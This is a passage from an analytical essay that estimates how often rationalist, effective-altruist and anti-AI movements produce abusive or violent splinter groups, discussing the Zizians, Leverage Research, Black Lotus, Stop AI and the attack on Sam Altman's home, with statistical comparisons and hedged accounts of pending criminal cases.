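The Workers Revolutionary Party was a British Trotskyist party that took that name in 1973, though Gerry Healy had led its predecessors since the 1940s. At its height it claimed several thousand members, but far fewer were active. In a 1985 letter, Healy's secretary accused him of sexually abusing women in the party and listed 26 of them. The party expelled him that October and split within weeks. Healy's supporters called the accusations a pretext for a political coup, and no court ever tried the accusations. If the letter was accurate, the abuse had gone on for years in a party that published a daily newspaper and had many hostile rivals watching it.

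These cases show that groups can be abusive even when their movement is committed to rigorous thinking. Psychoanalysts undergo analysis themselves to recognise their own motives, Rand made reason her highest value, and Marxists regarded their theory as a science. But people wrote about these groups because of the harm, so the cases can't show how common abuse is in such movements, or whether the ideas make it more or less likely.

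### A sample that could give a rate

For psychoanalysis, a researcher could start with the training institutes that advertised in psychotherapy journals, and for Objectivism with the local organisers who ran Branden's taped lecture courses in dozens of cities. The researcher could then draw 300 groups at random, including ones that had closed, and trace former members through old newsletters and address lists rather than through support networks for survivors. The researcher should ask them about specific acts, such as whether a leader had sex with someone in his care, not whether the group was a cult.

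Surveying even a few former members of each group could identify most of the abusive groups. Suppose that 6 of the 300 groups were abusive, and that a third of the former members of those groups knew about the abuse and would report it. With five respondents per group, the chance of at least one such report from an abusive group is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87 per cent, so the survey would probably find five of the six. But if 2 per cent of former members of harmless groups gave a mistaken or malicious report, about 28 of the other 294 groups would also come under suspicion. The researcher would therefore have to investigate about 33 groups in depth, ideally with investigators who didn't know the groups' reputations.

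If that work correctly identified all six, the rate would be 2 per cent, with an exact confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. Researchers could ask the same questions about newer groups, such as Leverage Research and Black Lotus from the rationalist community. But if victims elsewhere take as long to report abuse as many victims in the American church did, a reliable rate would have to come from groups founded before the mid-1990s, and it might not apply to communities that formed online.

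## Counting harmful groups from the rationalist and effective altruism communities

LessWrong opened in 2009, so most rationalist groups are too young for a count of abuse to be close to complete. Three already have well-documented accounts of serious harm: the Zizians, Leverage Research and Black Lotus. Prosecutors have brought charges over killings only in the Zizian case. Most of the evidence about Leverage and Black Lotus comes from former members.

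### The Zizians

"Ziz" is the online name of Jack LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s and attended rationalist events there. A handful of readers gathered around her, and some lived on boats for a while to avoid the area's rents. Outsiders later named the group after her. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press story, describes the members as gifted young computer scientists with apparently radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and the treatment of animals. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to a later Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

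The group broke openly with the community in November 2019, when LaSota and three others protested at a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity that runs workshops on clearer thinking. Police arrested all four. Authorities allege LaSota later faked her death to evade the resulting charges. Brennan says members tend to isolate themselves from their former friends, and that the group has no former members to interview. The group had therefore become a splinter group, separate from the community in both membership and authority, before anybody died.

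News reports usually link the Zizians to six deaths.

| Who died | When and where | Tie to the group | Alleged or reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | California, November 2022 | Member | Shot by a landlord, Curtis Lind, during an attack on him |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Parents of a member | Prosecutors accuse their daughter and unknown accomplices |
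| Curtis Lind | California, January 2025 | Landlord and witness | Prosecutors accuse a man with disputed ties to the group |
| David Maland | Vermont, January 2025 | Border Patrol agent | Prosecutors accuse a member |
| Felix Bauckholt | Vermont, January 2025 | Member | Shot by another agent in the same incident |

Four of the dead were outsiders and two were members whom outsiders shot. Even if prosecutors prove every charge, the Zizians will have killed four people, not six. Court TV's *Zizian group member pleads not guilty to murder of Vermont border agent* refers to six killings linked to the group, and VTDigger to a string of six homicides. Readers could easily take either phrase to mean that the Zizians killed all six.

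Prosecutors filed the newest charges on 24 June 2026, accusing Michelle Zajko of murdering her parents in Pennsylvania, and of burglary and conspiracy. The district attorney said he was certain she had been in the house and arranged the deaths, but he did not know who her accomplices were, found it hard to suggest a motive and admitted, "We don't have a smoking gun." Zajko denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

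In Vermont, the driver of the car that Maland stopped has pleaded not guilty to murdering him and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account, arguing that agents wanted to detain her and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). In July the lawyers added that there were reasons to doubt officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In late September a federal judge held the first hearing in more than a year and said she would start supervising the exchange of evidence (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). She set the next hearing for 23 November.

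The California cases had not reached trial by early 2026. Two members faced charges over the 2022 attack on Lind, and the court had suspended one defendant's case to assess their fitness to stand trial. The man accused of killing Lind was in jail awaiting trial.

LaSota and Zajko have been in jail in Maryland since February 2025, when police arrested them and a third member on trespassing, gun and drug charges. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge ordered a competency evaluation in that case, and by November she was preparing to represent herself, as Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Authorities describe her as the group's leader, but she is charged with gun, drug, trespassing and obstruction offenses, not with the killings.

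Lind's death is the hardest to attribute to the Zizians. Brennan found little sign that the man accused of killing him had been in contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. In a 2025 letter described in WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*, Zajko wrote that there were "multiple groups" and that she and her friends were "not with" him. But the accused man had applied for a marriage licence with the woman accused in Vermont, and Lind was the main witness against two Zizians. A strict count would exclude Lind's death until a trial establishes the connection, lowering the total to three.

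The Zajkos' deaths may also have had nothing to do with the group's aims. The best reason to class the Zizians as violent is therefore the 2022 attack on Lind, which allegedly involved several members acting together. This classification is provisional because no court has yet tried the charges. If two separate groups committed the killings, as Zajko's letter might suggest, the community would have produced two violent groups, or one violent group and a lone attacker.

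### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Brennan's article, published in August 2025, is the most detailed study of harmful rationalist groups. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups on the edge of the community, and others who remembered its early years. The interviewees included former partners and clients of Brennan's, and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably explain why people spoke so openly in a community that is often hostile to outsiders. They also make it harder to know whom Brennan missed, or which questions seemed too awkward to ask a friend.

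Brennan's estimate of "perhaps half a dozen" groups is an insider's impression. Nobody else can check the list, because Brennan doesn't name the apparently harmless groups, to protect their privacy. The estimate also covers only groups with very strange beliefs, which attract attention partly because some of them do harm. Finding three harmful groups among those six therefore doesn't mean that half of all rationalist groups are harmful.

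Leverage's researchers wanted a general theory of the mind, which they called Connection Theory. They used a technique called charting to diagram how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and another called belief reporting, in which people resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. A person who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the answer reflected only a passing irritation.

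Later the researchers took up bodywork and other alternative practices, and began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. People in the affected teams had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even when deciding who would fetch the groceries.

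According to the interviewees, no single leader was responsible for the harm. In the worst teams, the same people both suffered and inflicted it. Brennan describes a trainer who broke a colleague down in a six-hour session and then lay awake with panic attacks from her own session. Many researchers relied on Leverage for housing, meals, therapy, friends and romance, and some were helpless when they left. Managers disliked firing anyone, so they moved people who were harming others, or being harmed by the techniques, from team to team. The teams kept their work secret from one another, so members of the healthier teams couldn't easily see what was happening in the others.

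Former members had described some of this before. In October 2021 one of them published a long account of her time at Leverage, including gruelling sessions with trainers, a shared fear that other members were secretly influencing their minds, and severe distress after she left. Leverage had ended its original project in 2019 and continued as a smaller research organisation. It responded to the account with its own inquiry, and reported in 2022 that members' experiences had ranged from very good to very bad. Leverage had an interest in the result, but Brennan's interviewees describe the same range.

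Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, depended much more on one man. Its members used ideas from a roleplaying game and other sources to free themselves from social norms, and its leader supposedly understood those ideas best. Brennan describes him as an alleged rapist, and one interviewee reported sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others about it, and if only one agreed with him, he sent that person to talk to the objector. CFAR, which had allowed him at its events, publicly admitted in 2018 that it had mishandled earlier complaints about him.

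Some members still value parts of the experience. One had been in a dead-end job for years when the leader put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days, managed a dozen people and found he was good at it. Another said the camp led to beautiful experiences when the leader was away.

If the accounts are accurate, both groups count as abusive.

### Groups that stayed functional

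When Brennan asked interviewees what they did all day, people in and near the harmful groups described talking endlessly about psychology and one another, including tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed selfishness. Former residents of Benton House, the early group house, talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job, writing posts for LessWrong and helping someone immigrate. Brennan concludes that rationalist groups tend to do well when they have goals in the outside world and badly when they spend long hours analysing their own members.

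The pattern also appeared within Leverage. The team that incubated a cryptocurrency was among the healthier ones, and other members regarded the teams that held ten-hour psychological sessions as more cult-like. CFAR is a useful test because its staff also worked on changing how people think. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Brennan says that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy, but doesn't seem to have been nearly as harmful as Leverage.

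This evidence is suggestive, but Brennan already knew which groups had gone wrong when choosing whom to interview and what to ask. Conflict can also cause long conversations, so existing trouble may sometimes have led to the ten-hour sessions. Black Lotus is a partial exception, because its members had to build a large camp in a desert by a fixed date and the abuse happened anyway.

### Complaints in effective altruism

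The best-known complaints about effective altruism concern sexual misconduct and the treatment of staff, rather than killings. In February 2023 *Time* magazine reported seven women's accounts of misconduct by men in the movement, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Later that month a trustee of the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism resigned over his past behaviour towards a woman. The Centre's community health team, which takes complaints and can bar people from its conferences, had known about the complaint about him since 2021.

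The movement's regular survey asks about members' backgrounds, views and satisfaction with the community. Women have tended to report somewhat lower satisfaction than men, but satisfaction scores don't measure how many were harassed. The community health team has described some of its cases and how it handles complaints. Its caseload depends on how many people know about the team and trust it, so a rise could mean more misconduct or more willingness to report it. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of effective altruists about specific acts of sexual misconduct.

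A fair comparison with other populations is therefore not yet possible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, estimated that about 6,500 people were active in effective altruism in 2019. If 30 per cent were women, the seven women who spoke to *Time* would be 0.4 per cent of them. In a 2018 national survey for the charity Stop Street Harassment, 81 per cent of American women said they had ever experienced sexual harassment or assault. This 200-fold difference is not evidence that effective altruism is safer, because the first figure counts only women who spoke to a journalist about one movement, while the second covers any harassment or assault in respondents' lifetimes, including catcalls.

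A proper survey would be feasible. Suppose that 10 per cent of women in effective altruism had received an unwanted sexual advance from a senior member in the past year, compared with 5 per cent in a similar professional community. A survey would need answers from about 435 women in each community to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. About 3,500 people took the movement's 2022 survey, and more than a quarter were women, so its organisers could reach enough of them. They would have to ask both communities the same questions and match respondents by age, since most effective altruists are young.

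Complaints about how small organisations treat their staff are just as hard to turn into a rate. In 2023 two former employees of Nonlinear, which incubated AI safety projects, said its leaders had isolated and underpaid them while they all lived and travelled together. Nonlinear disputed most of this and published a long rebuttal. Like Ayn Rand's circle, Nonlinear should be counted only as a borderline case. Leverage could be counted twice, because it drew members from the rationalist community and also organised some of the first large effective altruist gatherings. A combined count should include it only once.

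### One violent group among how many?

Nobody has listed the small groups that rationalists and effective altruists have formed, so any estimate of the harmful share has to assume a total. The table gives exact 95 per cent intervals for three assumed totals. "Harmful" means violent or abusive, and the three harmful groups are the Zizians, Leverage and Black Lotus.

| Small groups assumed | One violent group | Three harmful groups |
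|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% (0.05% to 10.6%) | 6% (1.3% to 16.5%) |
| 100 | 1% (0.03% to 5.4%) | 3% (0.6% to 8.5%) |
| 200 | 0.5% (0.01% to 2.8%) | 1.5% (0.3% to 4.3%) |

Adding Nonlinear would raise the middle estimate for harmful groups from 3 to 4 per cent. Treating the Zizian killings as the work of two groups would raise the middle estimate for violent groups to 2 per cent, with an interval from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Undiscovered abuse could raise the figures for harmful groups much further. If only half of the abusive groups have been discovered, the true number is four instead of two, and the middle estimate becomes 5 per cent.

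The choice of denominator matters more than any of these corrections. Effective altruism has several hundred local and university groups, and readers of the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten meet in well over a hundred cities. With 400 groups on the list, the violent share would be 0.25 per cent, and the upper end of the interval would be 1.4 per cent. But most of these groups only meet for an evening or so. If the list included only groups whose members lived together or spent most of their time on the group, it might have 20 entries. The violent share would then be 5 per cent, with an interval from 0.1 to 25 per cent. This second estimate is more relevant to a person deciding whether to move into a group house, even though it is so imprecise.

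Roughly 0.5 per cent of new American religions turned violent. If rationalist and effective altruist groups turned violent at the same rate, one violent group would be unsurprising. The chance of at least one would be 22 per cent among 50 groups, 39 per cent among 100 and 63 per cent among 200.

The comparison looks worse for these communities when it accounts for how long the groups existed. The new religions had existed for about 20 years on average, and their rate was 0.25 violent groups per 1,000 group-years. If 100 rationalist and effective altruist groups had lasted four years each, one violent group would give a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 group-years, ten times as high. At the religious rate, the chance of at least one violent group among them would be about 10 per cent. The interval for the higher rate runs from 0.06 to 14, which includes the religious rate. The religious count also included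 only groups that killed several people. The Zizians would meet that threshold only if prosecutors prove at least two of the killings and connect them to the group.

People are also making this calculation only because of the Zizians. If ten young movements each had a 10 per cent chance of producing a violent group, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would.

### Killings per member

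Another approach is to compare the killings attributed to the group with the number that an ordinary population of the same size would commit:

killings per member-year = attributed killings ÷ (average membership × years)

The calculation uses the four outsiders' deaths and the 16 years from 2010 to 2025, when the general US homicide rate averaged about 5 per 100,000 people a year. The number of members is much less certain. About 1,500 people answered LessWrong's 2014 survey, which gives a low figure for rationalists alone, and the two communities overlap. The table therefore covers a wide range of average sizes for the two communities combined.

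| Average membership | Member-years | Attributed killings per 100,000 member-years | Killings expected at the general rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32,000 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 80,000 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 1.3 | 16 |

At an average of 5,000 members, the rate equals the general one. Mistakenly counting all six deaths would raise it to 7.5 per 100,000 and make members of these communities seem 50 per cent more likely to kill than other Americans. Counting only from 2022, the year of the first death, would give four killings in four years among 5,000 people, or 20 per 100,000 a year. That figure is misleading because the period is chosen because the killings happened in it.

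The general population is a lenient comparison because most members of these communities are well educated and many have well-paid jobs, while homicide is concentrated among people with far fewer advantages. Assuming that people with similar backgrounds commit one killing per 100,000 people a year, 5,000 members would be expected to commit 0.8 in 16 years. Four killings would be five times as many, and the rates would match only if membership averaged 25,000. The general rate also covers all homicides, including domestic killings and robberies, but nobody has searched for ordinary homicides by rationalists or effective altruists, so four could be too low.

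The four killings are also not independent events, because they happened in three incidents and all the people accused allegedly belonged to one small circle or had ties to it. Without that circle, the known total would be zero. The calculation is therefore little help in estimating how dangerous a typical member is.

### Unusually prone, or only unusually interesting?

One of Brennan's interviewees thought that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". On this view, workplace bullying, rape and murder happen everywhere, but people talk more about them when the culprits have a complicated philosophy. This fits the comparison of killings per member reasonably well. It also fits these communities' habit of writing long public essays about their own failures, which let an outsider learn far more about Leverage than about most small companies where employees were just as miserable.

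Even if the two communities have an ordinary rate of killing per member, they have probably been unusually prone, compared with the general public, to producing violent groups like the Zizians. Most murderers have no organised group behind them, and a group whose members allegedly attacked several people in three states is much rarer than a murder. Suppose that the two communities averaged 10,000 members. The United States has about 34,000 times as many people, so if other Americans formed violent groups at the same rate, there would have been roughly 34,000 such groups since 2010. Apart from criminal gangs, there is no sign of anything close to that number. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the communities were singled out because of the Zizians, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

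That is a low bar, because most people don't belong to any intense movement. It is more useful to compare with other small communities whose members live together, hold unconventional beliefs and want to change the world. Such a community could easily produce one violent group by chance, and the evidence can't show whether the underlying risk is higher, lower or about the same.

The argument is even less settled for abuse. Brennan gives one reason to expect a higher rate. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or cut off from their families, and people with nowhere else to go find it harder to leave. But Brennan also calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional" and says most groups of friends who shut themselves in a house to discuss grand theories just waste their time. Both observations could be true of many other subcultures.

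The Bay Area may explain part of the pattern. Brennan points out that groups there unconnected to rationalism, such as the retreat centre Esalen and practitioners of a conversational technique called Circling, also become absorbed in psychology and their own relationships. A researcher could compare rationalist group houses with other shared houses in Berkeley, Leverage with start-ups of the same age, and Black Lotus with other Burning Man camps, asking former members of each about the same acts. If the rationalist groups had more abuse than their neighbours, the interviewee would be wrong. If the rates were similar, the place, the living arrangements or the kind of people they attract would be better explanations than rationalism.

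## Judging the violence around opposition to AI

None of the Zizians' alleged victims worked on AI. Since late 2025, however, police have investigated an alleged threat and an attack against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both suspects had spent time in groups or online forums that campaign against advanced AI, and two organisations, PauseAI and Stop AI, come up in both cases. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US is its separate American counterpart. Stop AI started in San Francisco in 2024 and is best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

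### The Stop AI co-founder

Stop AI is a splinter group of PauseAI. Its two founders met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow (UnHerd, 2026). Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Fortune that she "kicked them out" over their plans to break the law (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

In November 2025 one of Stop AI's founders allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during an internal dispute. A fellow member remembered him saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to an Atlantic article quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces a statement in which Stop AI said it had kept him away from its funds, told the police he might be a danger to AI developers, and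 expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault, when he accepted responsibility. They stayed in touch until 20 November and did not think he had a weapon.

The next morning he missed a court hearing over an earlier arrest for blocking OpenAI's doors. Members found his flat unlocked and empty, and alerted the police and company security staff. OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because callers had told police that he was threatening to go there and murder people. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, so it is unclear whether he made one. The group also feared that he might harm himself, which suggests that he was distressed but doesn't establish that he had a mental illness.

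There is no report that he attacked anyone outside Stop AI. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman, and in July Kahan (2026) described his disappearance as a mystery in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site Ynet.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a lit incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The fullest public account is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). Such an affidavit gives only the prosecution's side, and only enough of it to justify an arrest.

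Villalobos describes a three-part document, apparently written by Moreno-Gama, that police found on him. It is unusually direct evidence of motive, if it is genuine. In the first part, the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated further killings, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the writer also asked readers to join his movement. This is some evidence that he was not acting for an existing group, since he would then have had less reason to start his own.

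Federal prosecutors have charged him with attempting to destroy property and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes incendiary devices under federal law. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announced more serious state charges. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). As of July, no court had tried any of the charges, and a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

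The defense and prosecution disagree about his mental health. In April his public defender said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood what he believed was his mission (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). At the July hearing the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyer said he had been acutely psychotic but that the defense was not seeking that option for now (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

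The diagnosis makes the district attorney's statement in April look premature, though it doesn't establish the suspect's state of mind that night. Psychosis also wouldn't rule out an ideological motive, because people with psychosis often build their delusions from things they have read or heard.

Police have also looked for an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of his plans could have made it.

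Two days after the firebombing, Altman's security guards heard a gunshot from a passing car. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun and later released them. Prosecutors had not formally charged either when Metro Weekly published *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026). Despite that headline, OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident was unrelated and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted the house. Good Morning America reported that the target was unclear. Without evidence of a motive, the shot shouldn't be counted as violence against AI companies.

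### Group, adherent or stranger?

Moreno-Gama had some contact with both protest organisations. PauseAI says he joined its server on Discord, a chat platform, two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore says that the server is open to the public, that PauseAI US organises elsewhere, and that Moreno-Gama never had an official role. Stop AI says he joined its online forum several months before the attack, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped taking part.

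Both organisations have an interest in playing down these ties, but their accounts are specific enough for investigators to check against the servers' records. If the accounts are accurate and a court convicts him, he is best classed as a lone adherent and counted in the separate tally of individuals. He shared the movement's central fear and visited its forums, but nobody has produced evidence that any organisation directed, encouraged or helped him. If police find an accomplice, the two of them might count as a very small violent group, though not as a branch of PauseAI or Stop AI.

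Stop AI does not meet the definition of a violent or an abusive group either. The one alleged assault happened in a quarrel between members, was not repeated and was not committed for the group's aims, and Stop AI expelled the man. Blocking doors is illegal, but it injures nobody and need not damage property. The two organisations have therefore produced no known violent splinter group, though one former leader has been accused of an assault and a threat, and one forum user has been accused of attempted murder.

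The co-founder's case is the more worrying of the two for the movement, even though nobody outside it was hurt. PauseAI could hardly have known much about one user who posted occasionally, but the co-founder had helped to set Stop AI's tactics. The founders had left a law-abiding organisation for one that broke the law peacefully, and the co-founder then apparently gave up on peaceful methods too, though no one else is known to have done so.

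Both organisations had rules against violence before these incidents. The best evidence for PauseAI's rule is that it gave up two committed activists rather than accept any lawbreaking. Stop AI's answer to Moreno-Gama shows that its forum already banned talk of violence, although that answer may also have led him to keep his plans to himself. Both organisations condemned the attack. A Stop AI leader, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising now mattered more, because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

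### How many people oppose AI?

One alleged attacker is weak evidence of how often opposition to AI turns violent without a count of the people or groups involved, and the largest available count is the wrong one to use. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition to data centres, reportedly counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in March 2026. If those counts are right, at least 437 of the 833 were either less than about three months old or new to the project's list. Even if none of the 833 has turned violent, many may have had little time to do so.

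People who oppose a local data centre usually worry about electricity bills, water, noise or land use. They can win by persuading a council to refuse permission, and if they lose, the harm they expect is limited. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction believe that everyone's life is at stake and that stopping one building would achieve almost nothing. If such beliefs make violence more likely, counting the two groups together would hide the effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most Americans are also pessimistic about AI's future impact, but generally because of concerns nearer than extinction, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

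The protest organisations' members are much harder to count. PauseAI's server and Stop AI's forum are public, so a list of users would include journalists, critics and people who visited once. If 5,000 people had taken a real part in either organisation, one attacker would represent a rate of 20 per 100,000, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 111. If the 833 local groups had 50 members each and a defender added them to the total, the rate would fall to about 2 per 100,000, but the risk of violence from people who fear extinction would be unchanged.

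Counting organisations instead of people gives even less information. If the only organisations counted are PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, and none is violent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of violent organisations is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming people who fear extinction for violence over local disputes. In April 2026 somebody fired thirteen shots at an Indianapolis councillor's front door and left a note. The Daily Wire reported the shooting as part of a rise in AI-related violence. If the gunman was angry about a data centre, the shooting is not evidence about whether warnings of extinction lead to violence.

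### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that extreme acts are unsurprising when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She thinks such talk can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. Jenkins also blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI after the attack on Altman's home.

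The document attributed to Moreno-Gama fits this explanation, since it links the killing of executives to human extinction. But Weiss-Blatt considers only cases that ended in violence, as Pape did with suicide attacks, and leaves out everyone who believed the warnings and hurt no one. The warnings also came from Altman as well as from protesters. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

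Critics have a stronger case when they object to particular language. In a press release quoted by Techdirt, the Stop AI co-founder said that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of the people he loved and everyone else on earth. Someone can forecast that AI may kill everyone without suggesting how people should respond, but comparing a company's work to murder makes violence against its staff look like self-defence, even if the speaker then recommends a sit-in.

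Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment. His example is the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

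Most campaigners have remained peaceful. In October 2026 protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide demonstration for a freeze on AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). Two months earlier a woman had gone to jail for locking OpenAI's doors (IBTimes UK, *'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026). Even tactics like hers seem to have limited support. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) finds that AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than the urgency they express would suggest.

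Defenders can also take their argument too far, since a movement that acknowledges only its official members could disown almost any attacker. PauseAI's ideas may have influenced Moreno-Gama even though he held no position in it. But influence is a much less serious accusation than responsibility, and it is easy to make against anyone. Altman, for example, hinted in a post that a critical New Yorker profile might have inspired the attacks. He also accepted in the post that much criticism of his industry came from sincere concern, and asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric and tactics.

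This confusion may lead to closer surveillance of peaceful critics. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the AI company was building such a system and listed activism as a "global threat". AI companies have good reason to look for threats, since the April document listed executives' addresses and Stop AI itself warned companies about its co-founder. But checking public posts for threats is very different from keeping files on people who attend lawful protests.

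Monitoring is also error-prone because attackers are rare. Suppose one activist in 5,000 is dangerous, and a system flags 90 per cent of dangerous people and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 5,000 activists, it would flag about 50 harmless people and would probably catch the dangerous one.

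## Tracing how a group turns harmful and what high-stakes beliefs add

Knowing how a peaceful group becomes harmful would help police and companies tell dangerous activists from harmless ones. Nobody has followed a large sample of groups from beginning to end. Researchers have mostly worked backwards from groups that killed people or trapped their members, and each has concentrated on one part of the process. Together, their accounts suggest a sequence of six steps, though a group can skip some or take them in a different order. The steps fit killing better than abuse, because a leader can exploit members for decades without any confrontation with outsiders.

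### Six steps, and where groups stop

Harmful groups often recruit people who already distrust mainstream opinion. In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell named this pool of people and ideas the "cultic milieu". It includes believers in the occult, faith healing and alien intelligences, along with the magazines, lectures and informal meetings that connect them. These believers agree on little except that most people wrongly reject their ideas. Many are "seekers" who take up one teaching after another and regard each move as progress. In his entry "Cult" in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Campbell writes that the groups they form are typically short-lived because members soon move on. In a passage quoted by Lewis (2013), he recommended that sociologists study the milieu, which lasts, rather than individual groups.

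Rationalists' distrust of experts has sometimes served them well. Brennan points out that they reached correct views about Covid while others were still saying that masks didn't work. But an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians told Brennan that rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan adds that Yudkowsky's essays attract some readers who want an authority to perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving humanity, though most of them find an ordinary community instead. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, cautions that taking part in such circles online may or may not be a warning sign.

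The next step is separation from the parent movement. *Divided Not Conquered* (Perkoski, 2022) finds that armed groups usually split over ideology, leadership or strategy. Splinter groups whose members share a single grievance tend to be more united and last longer, and those that leave over strategy tend to attract the most hardline members. Something similar could happen in a peaceful movement if the people who find it too timid leave together.

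However, hardliners may not be capable of much violence. The political scientists Kaitlyn Robinson and Iris Malone compared militant groups with their splinters and found that the splinters carried out fewer attacks. *Splinter groups less violent than parent organizations* (Robinson and Crenshaw, 2023) attributes this to a lack of members, specialists and money rather than milder aims. For example, two groups that broke away from the Indonesian jihadist organisation Jemaah Islamiyah were too weak to match its violence. But a splinter group with a tenth of its parent's members could carry out fewer attacks and still be more violent per member. The finding also gives a peaceful movement little reassurance, because its splinter groups can't be less violent than it is.

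A group then loses its outside ties and the members who disagree. *Competitive escalation during protest cycles*, a draft chapter by the political scientist Donatella della Porta, explains that when a wave of protest fades, people on the edge of a movement, who are usually more moderate, tend to drop out first. The group can become more radical even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a group's 100 members favour violence. If 60 of the 80 moderates leave but only two of the radicals do, the share who favour violence rises from 20 to 47 per cent.

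Those who stay may also get used to violence gradually. One Italian militant whom della Porta quotes had burned factory bosses' cars and attacked neo-fascist offices before he went underground. Very few activists went that far. Della Porta (1995), in *Individual commitment in the underground*, estimates that the radical groups drew a few thousand people from the mass movement in Italy and a few hundred from the one in Germany.

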